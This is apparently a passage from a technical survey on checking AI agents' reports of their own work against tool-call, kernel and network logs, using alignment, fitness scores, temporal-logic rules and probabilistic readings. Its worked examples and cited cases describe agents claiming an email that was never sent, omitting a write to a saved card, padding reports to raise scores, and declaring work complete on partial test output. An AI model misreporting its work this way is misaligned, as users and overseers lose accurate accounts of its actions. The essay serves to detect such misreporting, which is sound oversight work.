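The grid is small for a typical coding session. With four claims and 59 tool calls, the medians that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, it has 5 × 60 = 300 cells. A process model is harder to align because it can allow an enormous number of sequences, especially if some of its activities can happen in parallel. The usual approach combines the model and the trace into one larger model, the synchronous product, in which every complete run is an alignment.

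A program then searches for the lowest-cost run, usually with the A\* algorithm. A\* always extends the partial path with the lowest sum of its cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path it selects has the lowest cost. In the flight example, the names alone give a good estimate. "Email itinerary" is missing from the log and three recorded activities are missing from the report, so any alignment must cost at least 4.

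In *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) worked out how hard it is to find the best alignment for different kinds of process model. Many process models are Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as activities happen. Even if each place can hold only one token, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the input.

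The problem is probably easier for process trees, which build a process from nested blocks of sequences, choices, loops and parallel work, but it is still NP-complete and has no known fast solution. If every activity name occurs only once in the tree, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A report that lists different actions in no particular order is such a tree, with one parallel block, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for agent reports.

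### The fitness score

Fitness turns the cost of an alignment into a score between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the cheapest alignment ÷ cost of matching nothing)

For an event log with many traces, van der Aalst and colleagues add up the costs over all the traces and calculate the worst case from the lowest-cost complete run of the model. In the flight example, matching nothing would leave three claims and five activities unmatched, at a cost of 8, so fitness is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

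With standard costs and a report in a fixed order, each match saves one claim-only and one log-only step, so the formula simplifies:

fitness = 2 × matches ÷ (claims + activities)

The number of matches is the length of the longest common subsequence, a measure Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to test whether reports drift toward plans. Fitness therefore has the same low maximum for short reports as their recoverability score, even when the reports are accurate.

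Fitness can also be high when few cases fit completely. In van der Aalst and colleagues' example of a process for reimbursement requests, one model has a fitness of 0.8 although it can fully reproduce only 455 of 1,391 cases. Most of the other cases share several steps with the model, and each shared step raises the score.

### Giving steps different costs

Mismatches don't all have to carry the same penalty. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest that skipping a payment might be penalized much more than skipping a minor check. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that treat some activities as milestones and impose a very large penalty for leaving them out. A checker could similarly penalize unreported payments and deletions more than other log-only steps.

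Suppose a checker assigns a penalty of 4 to each claim-only step, 2 to each log-only step that changes something and 0 to each log-only step that only reads. The alignment's total penalty is then 8, as in the last column of the table. The worst-case total is 18, made up of 12 for the three claims and 6 for the three recorded activities that change something (Book, Change payment method and Save file). Fitness is 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56.

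The score has gone up, although the new costs were meant to penalise the unrecorded email and the unreported write to the card. They also raised the worst case, to which the matched booking alone now adds 6. Two other possible reports of the same session show how misleading the score can be:

| Report | Fitness, standard costs | Fitness, weighted costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare fares, Book, Email itinerary | 1 − 4/8 = 0.50 | 1 − 8/18 = 0.56 |
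| Book | 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 | 1 − 4/10 = 0.60 |
| Compare fares, Book, View order, Save file, Email itinerary | 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 | 1 − 6/26 = 0.77 |

The longest report scores highest under both sets of costs. It still includes the unrecorded email and omits the write to the card, but it adds two true statements that few users would care about. An agent rewarded for fitness could learn to pad its reports this way. The one-word report makes no unsupported claim but scores lowest under standard costs.

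The list of unmatched steps is more useful than the score. Here, the checker knows from the list to look for a mail record and to compare the write to the payment method with what the agent said about the card. García-Bañuelos, van Beest and colleagues developed a method that returns such a list directly, as natural-language statements about behaviour that appears in the model but not in the log, or the reverse. A user could understand "The report includes an email, but the log contains none" without knowing about alignments.

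Partial matches can remove items from this list. Van der Aalst and colleagues allow two similar activities to match at a reduced cost, such as 0.8 for a casual and a thorough examination of the same request. Suppose a checker applied this to "Email itinerary" and "Save file" because both involve the itinerary. The lowest-cost alignment would pair them, giving a total cost of 2.8 and a fitness of 0.65. The email would no longer appear as unmatched, even though saving a file is not evidence that the agent emailed it.

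### Where a report differs from a process model

It is usually normal for a report to omit a recorded step, although a recorded step missing from a process model is a deviation. The weighting therefore assigns no penalty to reads, and some steps that appear only in the log matter much more than others.

When a process model allows many sequences, the alignment uses whichever one best fits the log. This suits a company that wants to know whether staff followed any permitted route, but it favors the agent when a report is vague. "I checked the change" could mean that the agent reread the file, ran a static analysis tool or ran the tests. If the checker accepts all three meanings, the alignment will use whichever one matches the log, and the claim will almost always pass. The checker should decide what the claim means before looking at the log, as with the claim about the saved card.

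### When the order is unclear

People often mention events out of order, and agents may too. "I booked the 9:40 flight after comparing fares, then emailed you the itinerary" puts the booking before the fare comparison, which happened first. A checker that assumed events happened in the order they were mentioned would align Book, Compare fares, Email itinerary with the log. It could match only one of the first two, so the alignment cost would rise to 6 and fitness would drop to 0.25, even though the sentence gives the right order.

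A partial order represents the report better because it fixes the order of some steps and leaves the rest open. Here the word "after" puts the comparison before the booking, and "then" puts the email after it. A plain list such as "fixed the tests, updated the docs and cleaned up the config" doesn't fix an order, so any order of those steps in the log should count as a match.

The log's events may also be only partially ordered. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich, 2020) gives an example from a hospital log whose timestamps show only the hour. Staff checked a patient's insurance and wrote a treatment plan at 14:00, then contacted the patient's doctor and forwarded the patient to a ward at 15:00. The two ties allow four possible orders, and only one follows the hospital's process.

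Such ties are common in some logs. Van der Aa and colleagues tested three real logs and found ties in 6.1% to 93.4% of traces, depending on the log. One trace had 4,608 possible orders.

Van der Aa and colleagues use the rest of the log to estimate how likely each possible order of a trace's events is, and then add up the probabilities of the orders that fit the process. Existing methods either treated all possible orders as equally likely or accepted the trace if any order fitted. The estimates leave out the process model, because using it would favour the orders it allows. One estimate takes the traces that contain both activities A and B, and uses the share in which A came at some point before B. To save time, the program checks the most likely orders first and stops when the remaining ones could not change the result much. The approach reduced the average error by 59.0% compared with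 existing methods.

Estimating the order of events from the usual pattern works well for measuring how often a company follows its process, but is less suited to judging one claim. Suppose an agent reports that it ran the tests after its last edit, and the log records the edit and the test run in the same second. If tests followed edits in 95% of other sessions, the estimate would strongly support the agent's claim. But a checker is looking for exceptions, and the usual pattern does little to help find them. The checker should use the order of entries in the tool-call log if the calls ran one at a time, and otherwise leave the claim unresolved.

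### Non-action claims as rules

An alignment has no step for the claim "left your saved card unchanged". It marks the write to the payment method as a log-only step, just like saving the file, although only the payment change contradicts the report. A checker can handle the claim by turning it into a rule, such as "no writes to the payment method", that a single event can break.

Linear temporal logic is a standard language for such rules. Its operator G means "at every point", F means "now or at some later point", and ¬ means "not". *AgentLTL* uses a version of this logic for agents' tool calls. For example, G(search → F cite) means that the agent must eventually cite something after every search. The claims in the flight report could become these rules:

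| Claim | Rule | Result on the flight log |
|---|---|---|
| Compared fares before booking | F(open_offer ∧ F create_order) | Holds: e2 comes before e4 |
| Booked a flight | F create_order | Holds: e4 |
| Emailed the itinerary after booking | F(create_order ∧ F send_email) | No email event after e4 |
| Left the saved card unchanged | G ¬write_payment_method | Broken by e5 |

The first rule is slightly weaker than the claim because it accepts a single offer. AgentLTL can also express rules about counts and arguments, so a checker could require two different offers. The last rule assumes that "unchanged" means the agent never wrote to the card.

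A checker can detect a broken G rule as soon as the violation happens, but a broken F rule only when the session ends. Event e5 breaks the rule about the card, and no later event can repair it. The rule about the email can't fail during the session, because the agent might still send one. AgentLTL uses this difference to block tool calls before they run. It blocks only calls that would definitely break a rule. After the run ends, it checks the rules that require something to happen eventually.

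Even after the session ends, an email missing from the mail log counts as a violation only if the log is complete. AgentLTL classes every rule as satisfied or violated, so a checker without a mail log would need a separate way to mark the email claim as unresolved.

AgentLTL combines the results into a compliance score:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

If all four rules have equal weight and the email rule counts as broken, the flight report scores 0.5. As with fitness, adding easy rules that the log satisfies would raise the score, so the individual results matter more.

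### How well agents follow rules about order

In the *AgentLTL* experiments, seven models worked through 12 kinds of procedure with simple arithmetic tools. Each model ran 360 times per setting, with instructions that determined which calls to make and in what order. A correct answer was often weak evidence that the model had followed the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly with an average compliance of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B complied more, averaging 0.874, but answered only 43.3% correctly.

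Every model did worst on order. The models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls, compared with 86% to 98% of the checks on the number of calls. Some of these failures came from models that issued several calls at once when the procedure required them one after another. Still, a checker that only counts calls would miss most of what went wrong in these runs, and claims such as "I ran the tests after the last edit" depend on order.

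Five of the seven models followed the rules more often when the software blocked a rule-breaking call as a warning but let the model override the block. Four models did worst when the software ended the run after repeated violations, because they had no chance to recover.

*AgentLTL* also includes a rule more directly relevant to reports, which requires every identifier, file path and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool. The researchers tested it on 1,917 runs in which three models had to find functions and classes in 16 Python projects. With the default prompt, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered 49.7% of questions correctly, but none of its answers satisfied the rule. The researchers suggest that models often answered from memory instead of reading the files.

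This rule is an easy way to find invented details in agent reports, but it can't confirm that the agent did what it reported. In the earlier case where an agent reported "Created PR #117", the number could have come from a list the agent had read. A refusal also passes, because it contains no names or numbers to look up. A language model that judged the same answers accepted 6.4% as supported by the tool outputs, while the rule accepted 20.9%.

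### Writing the rules automatically

Small differences in the wording of these rules can change a verdict. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules from procedural manuals, such as a company's instructions for buying hardware. The basic rules are `call`, which requires a particular tool call, and `no_call`, which forbids one. Any argument that a rule leaves out can have any value. A `call` rule that only requires creating an order would confirm "booked a flight", but the rule for "booked the 9:40 flight" would also need to specify the departure time.

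MANTRA has two kinds of rule for requiring an order, `after` and `follows`. An `after` rule linking the email to the booking requires any email to come after the booking, so it holds even when the agent sends no email. A `follows` rule requires both events to occur in the right order. A checker that used `after` to test the claim "emailed the itinerary after booking" would pass it even with no evidence of an email.

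The `after` rule is still useful for claims such as "I changed nothing after the last test run". Combined with `no_call`, it forbids edits after that run. But if the agent never ran the tests, the rule forbids nothing, so the checker also needs a rule that requires a test run.

To check the language model's rules, Anand and colleagues also have the model write a separate description of when each tool may be used and what it changes. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical formulas, then looks for sequences of up to 16 calls that either the rules or the description allows but the other doesn't. For example, if a sequence satisfies the rules but orders a new monitor while one is in stock, the rules may lack a `no_call`. The language model proposes a repair and the solver searches again, for up to five rounds.

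The same method could expose ambiguous claims in a report. For example, "left your saved card unchanged" could mean that the card details stayed the same or that the agent never sent them to the server. If each reading were written as a rule, the solver would find a sequence that breaks only the second rule, in which the agent sends the stored card back to the server. This would show that the checker has to use one reading or the other.

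Of the 703 test cases that MANTRA generated across six domains, 285 (41%) entered the final benchmark. Some of the others might have passed with more rounds or human review. Anand and colleagues inspected all the cases that passed automatically and found none in which the language model had made the same mistake in both versions. They removed a few with other problems, such as rules that required an argument to match an exact string. A rule for checking a claim about an email could fail in the same way if it required the exact subject line.

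In tests of six models on the benchmark, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a missing call that a rule required or an ordering rule referred to. Because the benchmark records every tool call, a missing call is good evidence of failure. In an ordinary agent session, a call missing from the log may have been made but not recorded.

### Matching a description to a graph of system events

These rules need tool calls, and alignments need named activities. *Poirot* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2019) instead compares a written description directly with kernel events. It was designed to help an analyst check whether an attack described in a security company's published report has also happened on their own computers.

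The analyst turns the report into a small query graph in the same form as the provenance graphs described earlier. The report on one piece of malware, for example, describes a program that writes a file, adds a Windows registry entry so that it will start again, and connects to a server in South Korea. Software can draft such a graph from the text, but Milajerdi and colleagues consider an expert's corrections important because these drafts often contain errors.

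Poirot then searches for this pattern in the provenance graph of all recorded events, which may have millions of points. A single arrow in the query graph can match a long path, so nobody has to group the events into activities first. For instance, if the report describes a browser writing to a system file, the log may show the browser starting several processes, one of which writes the file.

The search has four steps:

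1. For each point in the query graph, Poirot lists the recorded items with a suitable name and type.
2. It starts with the point that has the fewest candidates, since a rare filename is a better clue than a common browser.
3. It follows paths forwards and backwards from there to find candidates for the other points.
4. It chooses the candidate for each point that adds most to the overall score. This is an approximation, because exact graph matching is NP-complete.

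The score of a path depends on how many unrelated programs an attacker would have to take over to produce it:

path score = 1 ÷ the smallest number of separate takeovers needed

Processes with a common ancestor count as one takeover, so an attacker can't lower the score by starting a long chain of extra processes. In the tests, paths that needed more than three takeovers scored zero. The alignment score is the average over all direct and indirect connections in the query graph, and Poirot reports an attack if that average reaches 1/3.

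Poirot found all ten attacks in an exercise run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, nine of them on its first attempt. The first scores above the threshold ranged from 0.45 to 1. It also detected seven families of real malware, with scores from 0.62 to 1. For three of the families, the recorded sample shared no usable filename or other fixed marker with the report, so tools that search for isolated markers couldn't identify it. In another case, the report attributed most of the actions to one process, but a different process performed them in the test. Poirot still gave a score of 0.86, because the first process was connected to the second.

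That flexibility would help with agent reports too. "I updated the files" should match even if a script or a second agent made the edits. The path score could also help separate the agent's work from the user's. If the user's mail program, started separately, read and sent the itinerary, the path would cross two unrelated programs and score 1/2 instead of 1.

But the threshold is meant for an analyst who wants to know whether an attack probably happened, and a partial match is enough to justify an investigation. Suppose an agent reports, "I saved the itinerary and emailed it to you." The query graph has two arrows, from the agent to the file and from the agent to the mail server. If the log records only the saved file, the score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. This is above Poirot's threshold, so the report would count as a match even though the log contains no email. To check a report, the program would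 need to check each arrow separately and list those for which it found no path.

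## Checking claims when an event could mean several things

The comparisons so far gave each event one meaning. In the flight log, for instance, event e4 (`POST /orders` with status 201) counted as a booking. But many airlines let customers hold a fare for a day or two before they pay, and a hold may create an order in the same way. A checker that picks the wrong meaning can reach the wrong verdict without showing that the event was ambiguous.

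### Recognising activities in network traffic

These doubts are especially large for network traffic, which computers send in small pieces called packets. Traffic is a useful record because even programs that keep no log produce it when they use a network. But one activity can produce hundreds of packets, mixed with packets from other activities. Zhong and Lisitsa (2022), in *Can process mining help in anomaly-based intrusion detection?*, turned packets into an event log, ran standard process discovery tools on it, and found this direct approach ineffective.

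In *From Network Traffic Data to Business Activities* (2021), Engelberg, Hadad and Soffer first asked whether business activities leave recognisable patterns in network traffic. They labelled simulated traffic with the activity that produced it and modelled the traffic for each type of activity. The models fitted the traffic well, including in other areas of business. The harder problem was finding these patterns when several activities ran at once.

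*An uncertainty-aware event log of network traffic* (Engelberg, Hadad and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated company with two processes, hiring and purchasing. Staff computers communicated over HTTP with Odoo, a web application for running a business, and Odoo used a PostgreSQL database and a mail server. The team kept only web packets, mail packets and the database packets that added or changed data, which cut the average from 965 packets per activity to 42. This filter discards database reads, which might be the evidence for a claim such as "I checked the customer's record".

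For training, the team recorded 250 runs of each process with each activity run in isolation, so they knew which activity had produced each packet. For testing, they ran ten cases of each process in parallel, starting ten seconds apart, and marked the activities by hand.

### How a conditional random field labels packets

The team trained two conditional random fields, the type of model that Tax used to label events. Such a model takes a sequence of observations X, here the packets, and gives a probability to every possible sequence of labels Y:

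P(Y | X) = exp(Σₜ Σₖ θₖ fₖ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, xₜ)) ÷ Z(X)

Each feature function fₖ tests for a pattern in a packet, its label and the label before it. Training sets the weights θₖ, which are high for patterns that usually go with correct labels. Z(X) is the sum of the exponential term over all possible label sequences, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In this study, the information about each packet also included the five packets before it and the ten after it.

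Suppose two packets both look like the beginning of an activity, and each can be labelled "start" or "other". Each "start" label adds 2 to the score, but two starts in a row also subtract 3.

| Labels | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, start | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Start, other | 2 | 7.39 | 0.40 |
| Other, start | 2 | 7.39 | 0.40 |
| Other, other | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

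Taken alone, each packet looks like the start of an activity, but the model gives a probability of only 0.15 that both are. That is sensible if activities happen one at a time, but two starts in a row are normal when activities overlap. *Event Abstraction for Enterprise Collaboration Systems to Support Social Process Mining* (2023) criticises Tax's method because it can't detect overlapping activities.

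Engelberg, Hadad and Soffer dealt with overlap by using one model for the boundaries of activities and another for their type. The program works in four steps:

1. The boundary model labels each packet as the start of an activity, the end of one, or neither.
2. From each start, the program takes a window of packets that follow, and from each end, a window of packets that precede it. For hiring, the windows were 41 and 7 packets long.
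3. The type model labels the packets in each window, and the most common label wins. To reduce interference from other activities, the program removes one network connection at a time and keeps the answer with the highest probability.
4. The program groups activities into cases, using values that were good signs of a case in the training data. It pairs each start with an end of the same type.

These are the results for the overlapping cases:

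| Measure | Hiring | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding starts (F1) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Finding ends (F1) | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Naming the activity from its start (average F1) | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Naming the activity from its end (average F1) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Fitness of the finished log | 0.92 | 0.69 |

These are good results for raw traffic. *From network traffic data to business activities* (2023), a later article from the same line of work, also reports high precision and recall for overlapping activities. The boundary model's 99% overall accuracy is less impressive because 1,224 of the 1,298 packets in the hiring test were neither a start nor an end. A program that labelled every packet "neither" would have scored 94%.

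In the purchasing test, the program recognised six of the eight payments from the starts of activities and labelled one other activity as a payment. If an agent had made all eight payments and reported them, a checker would have found no event for two of its true claims. The fitness score doesn't measure this kind of error directly, because it compares the finished log with the official process. If the program swapped the payments of two cases, both cases could still fit that process perfectly.

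The method would also be hard to use on an agent that browses the open web. The models used details such as the name of the operation that a request called, which encryption normally hides from an outside observer. They also needed recordings of each activity in isolation, which a company with a test system can make but a checker can't make for every website an agent might visit.

### Ten billion readings

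The type model gives a probability for each activity, and choosing the most likely activity discards the other probabilities. Engelberg and colleagues therefore published logs that keep them all. One event in the hiring process has a probability of 0.38 of being a résumé review and 0.18 of being a new job application. The other five activities each have a probability below one in a trillion. These seven values add up to 0.57. The paper does not explain the remainder, which may be the probability that the packet belongs to none of the seven activities.

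A *reading* of a trace assigns one activity to each of its events. The hiring log has ten traces with an average of 7.4 events, and Engelberg and colleagues count an average of about 10 billion readings per trace. The longest trace accounts for 96% of all readings, which raises the average far above the median of 412,972.

Even the median number of readings overstates the uncertainty. The smallest traces have four events and 2,401 (7 × 7 × 7 × 7) readings, so the count allows each event to have any of seven activity names, however improbable. The ten cases contained 37 activities, so the log's 74 events appear to be their starts and ends. If the start and end of an activity must have the same name, a four-event trace has 7 × 7 = 49 readings, and if only two names are plausible for each activity, it has four.

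### Keeping every reading

A checker can keep every possible reading of an event and check each one, as van der Aa, Leopold and Reijers do in *Efficient process conformance checking on the basis of uncertain event-to-activity mappings* (2020). They introduced the method in 2017, with an example in which an event called "Product obtained" could mean that staff fetched a product from the warehouse or manufactured it.

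The method represents a trace t as a *probabilistic behavioural space*, a pair (S, φ). S is the set of activity sequences that t might stand for, and φ gives each sequence σ a probability. The probability that the trace complies with a process model M is the sum over the sequences that comply:

P(t complies with M) = Σ φ(σ), for every σ in S that complies with M

The method checks a sequence by comparing pairs of activities. For each pair, the model may require a fixed order, allow any order, or forbid both in the same case. In the 2017 example, staff may fetch a product or manufacture it, but not both. In one trace, staff fetched the product and then either did something the model allows, with probability 0.8, or also manufactured it, with probability 0.2. The trace therefore complies with probability 0.8, whereas a checker that kept only the more likely reading would have passed it. The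 result also shows which event the answer depends on, so an analyst knows where to look for more evidence.

A check can sometimes give a certain answer even when an event could mean several things. If an event could be either fetching or manufacturing, and the model allows both at that point, the trace complies either way. In the flight example, e4 might be a booking paid by card or by voucher, and the claim "booked a flight" is true in both cases.

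The 2017 evaluation measured how often this happens. The researchers simulated 1,000 traces for each of 598 process models from real companies, then shuffled, duplicated or removed events in some traces. In the unaltered logs, the usual approach, which needs a single mapping, gave a definite answer for 70.2% of traces, and the new method did so for 100%. When at least 60% of the traces contained altered events, these shares fell to about 22% and 66.4%.

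This is a large gain, but the test counted definite answers, whether or not they were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the candidate mappings, and the right mapping may be missing from the set. The test also counted only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so it can't show whether a value such as 0.8 is accurate.

### The flight claims with probabilities

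The flight log leaves two groups of events in doubt. Events e1 to e3 are a search and two opened offers, but the log doesn't include the route, so the agent may have been looking at a different trip. Event e4 may be a booking or a hold. Suppose a matcher gives a probability of 0.8 that e1 to e3 mean "compare fares" for the requested trip and 0.6 that e4 means "book". If the two are independent, we can multiply them:

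| Events e1 to e3 | Event e4 | Probability | "Compared fares" | "Booked a flight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare fares | Book | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | Holds | Holds |
| Compare fares | Hold | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Holds | Fails |
| Look at another trip | Book | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Fails | Holds |
| Look at another trip | Hold | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Fails | Fails |

Adding the relevant rows gives a probability of 0.8 for the first claim, 0.6 for the second, and 0.48 for both together. A checker that kept only the most likely reading, the first row, would mark both claims as supported, even though there is a 0.52 chance that at least one is false.

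A checker needs thresholds to turn these probabilities into verdicts. A simple rule is to pick a threshold c and mark a claim as supported if its probability is at least c, contradicted if it is at most 1 − c, and unresolved otherwise. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only exact ties unresolved.

| Claim | Probability | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared fares | 0.80 | Supported | Supported | Unresolved |
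| Booked a flight | 0.60 | Supported | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Both | 0.48 | Contradicted | Unresolved | Unresolved |

With a threshold of 0.5, the checker would accept each claim on its own but reject the two combined. This is a good reason to show a verdict for each claim and use a much higher threshold.

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the claim holds, A the cost of wrongly marking it as supported, R the cost of wrongly marking it as contradicted, and u the cost of leaving it unresolved, which is usually the cost of having someone look. "Supported" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and "contradicted" has an expected cost of p × R. Each is worth choosing only if it costs less than u:

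- Supported if p > 1 − u/A
- Contradicted if p < u/R

If wrongly accepting a booking is 20 times as bad as running a check, and a false accusation is ten times as bad as a check, the thresholds are 0.95 for accepting the claim and 0.1 for rejecting it. Accepting the booking at a probability of 0.6 would have an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 checks. For "compared fares", where a mistake matters little, 0.8 might be enough to accept the claim.

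A low probability that a claim holds may reflect missing evidence rather than evidence against it. If e4 was a hold and the log covers every order, the unpaid order contradicts the agent's claim that it made a booking. If e1 to e3 were for another trip, the log contains no comparison for this one, so the claim that the agent made one is only unsupported or unresolved. A checker should therefore add up the probabilities separately for each verdict.

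The probabilities also have to come from something other than the agent's report. If a matcher treats e4 as a likely booking because the agent reported one, it is using the report as evidence for itself.

### If the probabilities are not independent

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.6 gives the probability that both claims are true only if the meaning of e1 to e3 has no bearing on the meaning of e4. But an agent that was looking at a different trip might be more likely to place a hold. Suppose that e4 is a booking with probability 0.7 if the agent compared fares for the requested trip, and 0.2 if it didn't. The overall probability of a booking is still 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, but the probability that both claims are true rises from 0.48 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

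Without any assumption about how two claims are related, their probabilities p and q only limit the answer to a range:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

The range here is 0.4 to 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, assuming independence could decide the verdict, but at a threshold of 0.9 the pair is unresolved regardless of how the two are related.

The range gets wider with more events, which is a particular problem for claims that an agent did not do something. For example, an agent might claim "I deleted nothing" about a session with 59 tool calls, each with a 1% chance of being a deletion. If the chances are independent, the claim holds with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 0.55. If they are not, the probability can be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.99. So 99% confidence about each call is not enough to support the claim.

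In a preprint on uncertain logs, Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2020) note that such probabilities can depend on each other, but they assume independence to keep the mathematics simple. Van der Aa and colleagues' definition doesn't need this assumption, because it gives a probability to each whole reading. But one way they suggest to calculate that probability is to multiply the scores of the individual links, which assumes independence. A conditional random field doesn't need the assumption either, but Engelberg and colleagues' logs store a separate set of probabilities for each event, and multiplying those also assumes independence.

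### If the probabilities are wrong

A matcher is *calibrated* if its probabilities agree with how often it is right. Of the orders it gives a 0.6 probability of being bookings, about 60% should be bookings. If only 45% are, the probability that both flight claims are true falls from 0.48 to 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36.

Existing methods may be poorly calibrated. Van der Aa and colleagues suggest using similarity scores as probabilities, but a score for how alike two names are doesn't measure how often a match is right. If no scores are available, they give every reading the same probability. Two readings get 0.5 each, and adding a far-fetched third changes that to 0.33 each, although the evidence hasn't changed.

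The network traffic method may be overconfident for another reason. The team trained 150 candidate models and chose among them by the highest average probability, then chose the window lengths the same way. The program also keeps whichever answer has the highest probability after it removes a connection. All three choices favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct. The team measured how often the labels were right but did not check whether the probabilities were accurate.

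To test calibration, researchers could run agents on test accounts where they know which orders are holds, and compare the matcher's probabilities with the truth. They would need a fair number of cases. With 100 orders that the matcher rates at about 0.6, the measured share of holds has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With ten orders, the margin is about 30 points. The result might not apply to another airline, where holds could be much more common.

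### Bounds without probabilities

When nobody can give a sensible probability, a checker can still calculate the best and worst cases. In *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data*, Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2021) distinguish *weak uncertainty*, where the possible values and their probabilities are known, from *strong uncertainty*, where only the possible values are known. The uncertainty can concern an event's activity, its time, the case it belongs to, or whether it happened at all. For strong uncertainty, they calculate the lowest and highest alignment cost over all possible readings.

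One example comes from an intensive care unit in Italy. The log gives only a date for a patient's triage, which should come right after admission. If triage happened then, the trace fits the official process and its deviation score is 0. If it happened after the patient left, the score is 2, for one missing step and one misplaced step. In another trace, three stages of a radiology exam and the end of a consultation have no recorded time. Hospital staff knew that radiology exams take place between triage and discharge, which narrowed the possibilities, but the worst case still had a score of 6.

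The standard alignment in the previous section gave the flight report a cost of 4, which is the best case. If e4 was a hold, "Book" has no match on either side and the cost is 6. If e1 to e3 were also for another trip, nothing matches and the cost is 8. Fitness therefore lies between 0 and 0.5. With the probabilities above, the expected cost is 0.48 × 4 + 0.44 × 6 + 0.08 × 8 = 5.2. The emailed itinerary has no match in any of the four readings, so the doubts about the other events don't affect that finding.

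Aligning every reading separately soon becomes too slow. Pegoraro and colleagues instead build a single diagram, the *behaviour net*, that contains all the readings of a trace. It shows alternative activities as a choice and events in an unknown order as parallel steps. One search through the net finds the alignment with the smallest mismatch. In tests with process models of 20 steps and several kinds of uncertainty, this method took roughly a thousandth of the time needed to align each reading separately.

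The shortcut finds only the best case, which is the reading most favourable to the agent. A user would usually care more about the worst case, and to find that, the program still has to go through the readings. The best case can also hide real problems. In one experiment, Pegoraro and colleagues deliberately added false events to simulated logs, then marked 16% of all events as possibly not having happened. The best-case mismatch score fell by about 31%, because the search could treat events that didn't fit as recording errors. A checker that treated e5, the write to the payment method, as a recording error could clear the agent of changing the card.

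### Ambiguity in the claim itself

The word "booked" can be as ambiguous as the event. It could cover any order the agent created, including a hold, or only a confirmed order. *Checking process compliance against natural language specifications using behavioral spaces* (van der Aa, Leopold and Reijers, 2018) studies this problem in written descriptions of business processes. Human readers can often work out an unclear sentence from context, but a program has to assume a meaning and may draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers therefore kept every interpretation of the text, checked compliance against all of them, and tested the approach on 47 descriptions.

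A checker can do the same with a report by giving a result for each meaning of a claim, such as "booked a flight":

| Meaning | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| Created any order, including a hold | 1 |
| Created a confirmed order | 0.6 |

The checker should use the stricter meaning of "booked", and so the probability of 0.6, because most users would feel misled if they read "booked" and then lost an unpaid hold. Averaging the two rows would give a higher score. If nine users in ten would take "booked" to mean a confirmed order, the average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. But averaging rewards vague wording, since an agent could raise its score by choosing words with a second meaning that is easier to satisfy. It also mixes the question of what happened with the question of what the user will understand.

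When it isn't clear which meaning a user would choose, the checker can mark a claim as supported if it holds under every possible meaning, and as contradicted if the record shows the opposite under every one. Otherwise it should leave the claim unresolved and show the user the meanings that lead to different answers. The airline could confirm whether order 881 is a hold, but not whether the user counts a hold as a booking.

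## Checking claims about outcomes

"Fixed the bug" and "booked the flight" mean that the program no longer crashes and the traveller has a seat. A log event shows only that the agent attempted something or that a server accepted the request. Duffel, whose API lets programs book flights, has a separate status code, 202, for a request that succeeded but is still being processed. Neither 202 nor 201 (Created) shows whether anyone has paid for the ticket.

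A checker should first write down the claim's *postcondition*, the state that must hold if the claim is true. For "booked the 9:40 flight", the airline must have a paid order for that departure on the requested date. For "fixed the bug", the steps that used to cause the crash must no longer cause it in the version the user has. From weakest to strongest, the evidence can come from a check the agent ran, a query of the resulting state, or an independent re-run.

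### Checks the agent already ran

A test run in the log is the easiest evidence to get, because the log already contains the command and its output. Its weakness is that the agent chose what to test. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a database had to have the same indexes whether its tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the tests didn't show what happened to a table that already had a certain type of key. For such a table, the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes were there.

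The log may also contain only part of a check's output. Another agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for errors and bad formatting in code, and kept only the lines containing "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this line alongside error messages. The filtered output was good evidence that Biome had run, but not that the code was clean.

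### Querying the resulting state

A checker can look at the result directly instead of relying on the agent's choice of test. *OpenApps* (2025), a set of simulated apps for testing agents that use graphical interfaces, gives its scoring program the complete state of every app, such as all calendar events and messages. The program counts a task as complete only if that state meets every condition set for the task. This check is fast and repeatable, but someone has to write the conditions for each task. Outside a simulation, the checker also needs access to the real system. To check an airline booking, for example, it needs the traveller's login or an API key.

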